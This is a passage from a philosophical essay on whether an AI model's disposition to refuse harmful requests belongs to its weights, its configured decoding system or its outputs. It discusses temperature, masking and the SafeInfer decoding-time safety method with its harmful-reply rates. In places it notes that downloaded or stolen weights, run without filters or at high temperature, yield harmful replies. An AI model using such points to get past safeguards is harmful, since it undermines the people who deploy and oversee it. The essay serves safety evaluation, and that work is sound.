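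This view explains why the three figures are related, because the same logits produce all of them. It also fits the fact that training changes the weights, and that someone who copies the weights file gets whatever disposition training put there.

A disposition can also be present without showing. In an example from Mark Johnston's 1992 work, a glass filled with packing material would not break if dropped, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks its fragility. Alexander Bird made a similar point in 1998 with antidotes. *Unfinkable dispositions* explains that a poison is disposed to cause death, yet a person who swallows it may survive if they take an antidote. The antidote interrupts the process that would have led to death but leaves in place whatever makes the substance poisonous.

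A filter that deletes harmful replies works like an antidote, because the weights still produce the harmful text but the user never sees it. Anyone who copies the weights and runs them without the filter will see the harmful replies.

The comparison with masking fails for temperature. A glass can be taken out of its packing, but weights can't produce a reply without some decoding rule, so they have no behaviour of their own for a low temperature to mask. Temperature 1 isn't the weights' natural state either, even though it leaves the logits unchanged. If a developer doubles only the vectors and constants that the model uses to calculate its logits, every logit doubles, and the new weights at temperature 1 give the same probabilities as the old weights at 0.5. The developer has moved a decoding setting into the weights, so the division between weights and settings is partly a matter of convention.

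The main objection to the weights view is that weights alone can't guarantee a model will never do something. People who call a model aligned often mean that it would never help build a weapon. But without top-k or top-p, softmax gives a nonzero probability to any text that fits within the length limit. If a harmful answer has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 10%, the whole answer has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰, so it is possible even though nobody will ever see it. Every model would therefore have a disposition to comply if any nonzero chance counted as one, and no model would have a disposition to refuse if that required certainty.

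Defenders can reply that ordinary dispositions don't work like that either. A fragile glass sometimes survives a fall onto a stone floor, but people still call it fragile because it breaks easily in ordinary handling. A claim about weights can be equally modest, for example that fewer than one in 10,000 replies to a certain class of requests will comply at temperatures up to 1.

That reply works, but it means someone has to choose the range. A temperature of 2 is not a normal condition for a commercial service that fixes the temperature at 1, but it may be for someone who has downloaded the weights in order to misuse them. The weights do not determine which is normal. Solubility also depends on conditions. About two kilograms of sugar dissolve in a litre of water at 20°C, and nearly five at 100°C. Chemists still treat solubility as a property of sugar, but a solubility figure is incomplete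 without a temperature.

### The configured system

In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1996) argues that propensities belong to the whole arrangement. He begins by arguing against identifying the probability of a single event with a frequency. Suppose a loaded die lands on six about a quarter of the time, and someone throws it many times but uses a fair die for two or three of the throws. The fair die's throws belong to a series in which a quarter of the results are sixes, yet the chance of a six on each of them is one in six. Popper concludes that the probability depends on the conditions that produce the throw.

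A trick die can show that the probability belongs to the whole arrangement. The earlier example does not show this, because only the die changes. Suppose a die has a magnet hidden behind the face with one dot, opposite the six. On a wooden table it is nearly fair, but on a table with an iron plate under the surface it lands on six half the time. The die therefore has no definite chance of landing on six until the table is specified.

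In the example with three ways to refuse and one to comply, the model refused 60% of the time at temperature 1, 43% at 0.5 and never under greedy decoding. The weights alone therefore have no refusal rate, since the rate also depends on the decoding settings. A tester who draws 300 replies to a prompt is estimating the configured system's refusal rate for that prompt.

However, even if a disposition depends on outside conditions, those conditions may not be part of its bearer. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that an object can have a disposition partly because of things outside it. One of her examples is a key's power to open a particular door. If someone changes the lock, the key loses that power, although nothing has happened to the key. McKitrick calls such dispositions extrinsic, meaning that a perfect duplicate of the object could lack them.

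If one copy of a weight file runs on a service whose settings make it refuse, and an identical copy runs on a laptop at settings where it complies, then on McKitrick's account the first could be disposed to refuse while the second is not. The disposition would still belong to the weights, but examining the file would not reveal whether they had it.

Other philosophers hold that all dispositions are intrinsic. Seungbae Park lists Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis among them. *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park's paper, argues for a different definition, on which an object has a disposition if and only if it would interact with another object in a certain way under a certain condition. The key can then keep its disposition to open locks of a certain shape, whichever lock is on the door. The two copies of the weights also have the same dispositions, since each would refuse on the service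 and comply on the laptop.

Park's definition is more useful for safety. Under it, a file doesn't become safer or more dangerous just because someone has moved it, and the definition directs attention to what the file would do elsewhere. McKitrick's account is closer to how people talk when they ask whether the chatbot on a certain website will refuse.

#### Where the configuration ends

Anyone who attributes a disposition to the configured system has to say what that system includes. It clearly includes the weights, temperature and number format. It is less clear whether it includes other users' requests, which on many servers can change the batch size and therefore the rounding.

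Popper argues that someone who treats probability as objective can use relevance to separate an experiment's conditions from everything else they know. By that test, a factor belongs to the configuration if changing it would change the probability of a reply. This excludes the colour of the server's case but includes batch size, unless the kernels are batch-invariant, meaning that their results do not depend on it.

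Relevance alone is too broad a test for what counts as part of the system, though, because the seed is also highly relevant to a sampled reply. Once the weights, prompt, settings, batch and seed are all fixed, the reply is fixed too, and every probability is either zero or one. A system has a refusal rate between zero and one only if its description leaves something relevant unspecified.

Suppose a server uses greedy decoding, and a prompt gets a refusal when the batch is small and a compliant answer when it is large. If the batch is large 30% of the time, then over a typical week

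chance of compliance = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 30%

The chance is 100% when the system is busy and zero when it is quiet. All three figures are correct, each for a different description of the system. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, because the probability of a single event depends on which class of events one counts it in.

A defender of the system view can deal with this by adopting a convention that whatever the operator fixes is part of the configuration and whatever varies while the service runs is a condition. Other users' traffic is then outside the system, but anyone making a claim about the system has to state what traffic they assume. The EU's legal distinction between a model and a system serves a different purpose and does not settle the question. One drawback of the convention is that changing the temperature from 1 to 0.99 strictly creates a new system. Test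 results for the old system carry over only because the weights are the same and the formula for temperature is known.

### The outputs

On the outputs view, "aligned" and "misaligned" should describe what people actually receive, because weights on a disk and probabilities do not hurt anyone. If a service gives someone working instructions for a poison, that answer is just as dangerous even if the service gives such answers only once in a million replies.

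Popper describes a more general objection open to people who identify probability with frequency. They can argue that when we assign a propensity to a single event, we claim only that repeating the event under the same conditions would produce a series with certain frequencies. On this view, the word "propensity" adds only a metaphor to the frequencies.

Popper responds by comparing propensities to forces. Nobody sees a force, but physicists use forces to explain the accelerations they do see, and they can test the explanation against those accelerations. This reply is stronger for language models, because anyone can inspect the logits that produce the frequencies when a model's weights are open.

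The outputs view also has difficulty accounting for replies a model could have given but didn't. Two models can give the same refusal word for word, although one refuses that request every time and the other refuses it half the time. Calling the reply aligned therefore gives no information about what the next user who makes the request will get.

A service can produce very few harmful replies overall and still produce them much more often at a rarely used setting. Judging its alignment by the share of harmful replies in a large collection would hide this difference, as in Popper's example with the two dice. Suppose a log contains 10,000 replies to one harmful request, all sampled at a temperature of 0.5 except for three at a temperature of 2. With the probabilities from the first refusal example, about one reply in the log would comply. But each of the three exceptions had a 9.1% chance of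 complying, so the rate in the log would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know what happens at a temperature of 2.

A frequency can also differ from the underlying probability by chance. In *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, Rosenthal argues that no probability guarantees any frequency, and so objects to Popper's occasional definition of a propensity as a disposition to produce a characteristic frequency in the long run. A long run of throws with a fair die will probably contain about one sixth sixes, but it need not. Similarly, a service that sometimes complies can happen to refuse 300 times in a row.

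The outputs view can't help a developer decide whether to release a model, because the service has no outputs yet. The view is right that replies can be harmful, and that a person who receives a harmful reply has a complaint however rare such replies are. But a harmful reply doesn't show a harmful disposition, just as injuring someone doesn't show that a driver was careless.

### Four cases

The three views give different verdicts on cases described in earlier sections.

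| Case | Weights view | System view | Outputs view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the temperature cuts refusals from 60% to 43% | Same disposition under new conditions | A different system, which now usually complies | No verdict until someone gets a reply |
| Server load flips a near-tie under greedy decoding | Same disposition, close to indifference | Same system if load is a condition, different if load is part of it | One user's reply is aligned and another's is not |
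| A safety method at decoding makes unchanged weights refuse | Still disposed to comply, but masked | A different system, which refuses | The replies have improved |
| The same settings give one good reply and one bad one | No change | No change | One reply is aligned and the other is not |

#### A changed temperature

An operator who lowers the temperature needs to know how the new system behaves, and the system view correctly describes it as complying more often than it refuses. The operator would prefer to know this before making the change, and can predict it from the logits. Because the logits come from the weights, the weights view explains why the system behaves this way.

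#### A near-tie

Ordinary rounding differences change a model's choice only when two options have nearly equal scores, so a changed choice is evidence that the weights produce a near-tie. If the request is for help with a weapon, a near-tie between refusing and complying is a serious weakness, even if the server refuses every time when load is light.

The system view can miss a near-tie between a refusing and a compliant opening if the configuration includes greedy decoding and a fixed batch size. The tester would see only refusals and report a compliance rate of zero. If the operator then switched to sampling at temperature 1, and the two openings held nearly all the probability, about half of the replies would begin with the compliant opening. A tester who read the logits could have predicted this.

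#### A safety method that acts at decoding

*SAFEINFER* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) poses the strongest challenge to the view that a disposition belongs to the weights. It aims to make a model refuse harmful requests more often, using a two-step method that leaves the weights unchanged.

The researchers first show the model examples of unsafe questions with safe answers and record its internal activity. They average the activity of the parts that matter most and add the averages together, which gives a single vector, v. When a user sends a request, the software adds this vector to the hidden state h, the list of numbers inside one layer of the model:

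h′ = h + γv

where γ sets the strength.

The second step changes the token probabilities. The researchers train another model on harmful questions paired with harmful answers, so that it readily complies. For each token, the software takes the higher of the two models' probabilities and rescales the results so they sum to one. It then subtracts λ times this combined distribution from the first model's probabilities.

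The decoder uses the harmful model to identify tokens to avoid. Suppose the first model gives "Sure" 60% and "Sorry" 40%, while the harmful model gives them 90% and 10%. Taking the higher value for each token gives 0.9 and 0.4, which rescale to 0.692 and 0.308. With λ at 0.8, the subtraction leaves 0.046 for "Sure" and 0.154 for "Sorry", so "Sorry" has a probability of 77% after another rescaling.

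The table shows some of Banerjee and colleagues' results as the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful reply. HEx-PHI and AdvBench are existing sets of harmful requests, and HarmEval is one the researchers made.

| Model and test | Original | Vector only | Decoding step only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, HEx-PHI | 49.1 | 23.6 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama-2, AdvBench | 20.0 | 14.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
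| Mistral, HEx-PHI | 59.1 | 49.1 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Mistral, HarmEval | 35.1 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 29.1 |

The decoding step produced most of the reduction in the rate. The vector alone reduced it less, and on HarmEval it increased it for Mistral. In most of these tests, the two steps together gave the lowest rate.

On the weights view, Llama-2 still has its tendency to comply, and SafeInfer masks it as an antidote masks a poison. This describes the risk fairly, because anyone who runs Llama-2 without SafeInfer gets the original rate back, but it describes poorly what produces the refusals. Llama-2 complied with almost half of the HEx-PHI requests, and the researchers trained the second model to comply. Neither set of weights has a strong disposition to refuse those requests, but the combination refuses nearly all of them, so it is natural to attribute the disposition to the combination.

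It is less clear whether the combined system has a masked disposition to comply or none at all. Philosophers disagree about similar cases. One could say that a healthy bird in the air has a disposition to fall, which its ability to fly masks, or that it has no such disposition. For a safety decision, it is more useful to ask how easily the safeguard can be removed. An operator can switch off SafeInfer, so it is a less permanent part of the system than wings are of a bird.

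An operator could also switch SafeInfer on only after a classifier detects a harmful request. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* discusses objects that lack a disposition but would gain it as soon as the triggering event occurred, quickly enough to respond. Likewise, before a harmful request arrives, the running software has no strong disposition to refuse, yet it would refuse if asked. If the classifier counts as part of the configured system, there is no puzzle, because the system was disposed to refuse all along.

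#### One good reply and one bad reply

Suppose two users send the same request to the same service at the same settings. One gets a refusal, and the other gets a harmful answer that had a 10% chance of being generated. The weights and the configured system were the same for both requests. If the disposition belongs to either the weights or the system, the two replies are samples from a single disposition, which was already bad before either user wrote anything.

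Shanahan describes conversational models as able to play a whole distribution of characters at once, instead of one fixed character. On this view, some writers on AI and the mind might instead explain the difference by saying that the two users met different characters, one cautious and one reckless.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a talk at the Flatiron Institute, David Chalmers argues that the thing we talk to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, terms that leave open whether it has real beliefs and desires. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea through his comparison with an online shopping cart. Many machines may store and process the cart, but the customer still deals with one persistent object.

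Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates Chalmers considers for the interlocutor: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance spread over several machines, and a thread that links the hardware used over a conversation. Congdon thinks it is reasonable to ask where the interlocutor physically exists, but that the question leads to a dead end.

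Chalmers and Shanahan are writing about minds and characters, so their answers don't say what should be called aligned. But a conversation can have propensities of its own. Suppose the model complies with a follow-up request 60% of the time if it has already complied once, and 3% of the time if it has refused. Since it complied with the original request 10% of the time, the average for the follow-up is

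0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 8.7%

This average fits neither conversation. However, the earlier messages are part of the context for the next reply, so the system's probabilities given that longer context include both figures. A claim about alignment can therefore cover conversations by including prompts that contain earlier messages, without treating each conversation as having its own disposition.

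### A map from prompts and settings to replies

The weights view and the system view are compatible if they describe different parts of the same thing. Joshi and colleagues describe a language model as a function that takes a prompt and gives a probability distribution over replies. That description leaves out the decoder and the machine. Möller and colleagues add the machine: in their account of image classifiers, a trained model gives rise to a family of slightly different functions, depending on the hardware. Adding the decoding settings as well gives a map

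F_W(x, s) = the distribution of replies to prompt x under settings s

where W stands for the weights and s for everything the configuration adds to them, including the number format and the kernels. The weights determine the whole map. A configured system fixes s and so has one distribution for each prompt. An output is a single draw from one of those distributions.

Let q_W(x, s) be the chance that a reply drawn from this distribution is harmful. A claim that the weights are aligned, as far as harmful replies go, then has the form

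q_W(x, s) ≤ ε for every prompt x in X and every setting s in S

where X is a range of prompts, S a range of settings and ε the highest acceptable chance. This keeps Mellor's idea that the object has the disposition and Popper's idea that a probability needs a complete arrangement. It also removes "never" from the claim and puts a number in its place.

Without X, S and ε, it may be impossible to say which of two models is more aligned. Suppose two sets of weights have these rates of harmful replies to the same prompts:

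| Weights | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| B | 0.01% | 0.05% | 20% |

If an operator allows temperatures up to 1 and accepts a rate of 0.1%, only B meets the standard. If a developer wants to publish the weights and accepts a rate of 1% at any of the three temperatures, only A does. Two people may therefore agree on every number in the table and disagree about which model is safer because they apply different standards.

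A critic could object that s can contain almost anything, including a decoder that ignores the logits and always prints a refusal, or one that prints a stored recipe for a poison. With the refusing decoder, every set of weights would look perfectly safe. So s should include only settings under which the reply depends substantially on the weights. One check is to swap in other weights and see whether the replies change. Under SafeInfer, Llama-2 gave harmful replies to 3.6% of the HEx-PHI requests and Mistral to 34.6%. This suggests the original weights still matter, although SafeInfer's second model may also have differed between the two tests.

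The critic could add that even the weights view needs some configuration. A weight file is a list of numbers that does nothing until a program arranges them into layers and links tokens to words. With the wrong program, they produce gibberish. Defenders of the combined view can accept this and count the program as part of W, because training fitted the weights to it, whereas people routinely change the temperature and still get sensible text.

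Evidence for such a claim will be better for temperature, where a formula relates one setting to another, than for number formats and serving stacks, whose effects no formula predicts.

A developer could also abuse the choice of S by leaving out high temperatures at which the model fails and still describing the result as a fact about the weights. S should depend on who can change the settings. If a service fixes its settings and always applies SafeInfer, its operator can fairly limit S to that configuration. If someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, S has to include every setting a new user could plausibly choose, with SafeInfer switched off. The operator's earlier claim then no longer covers the ways people can use the model, even though the weights have not changed.
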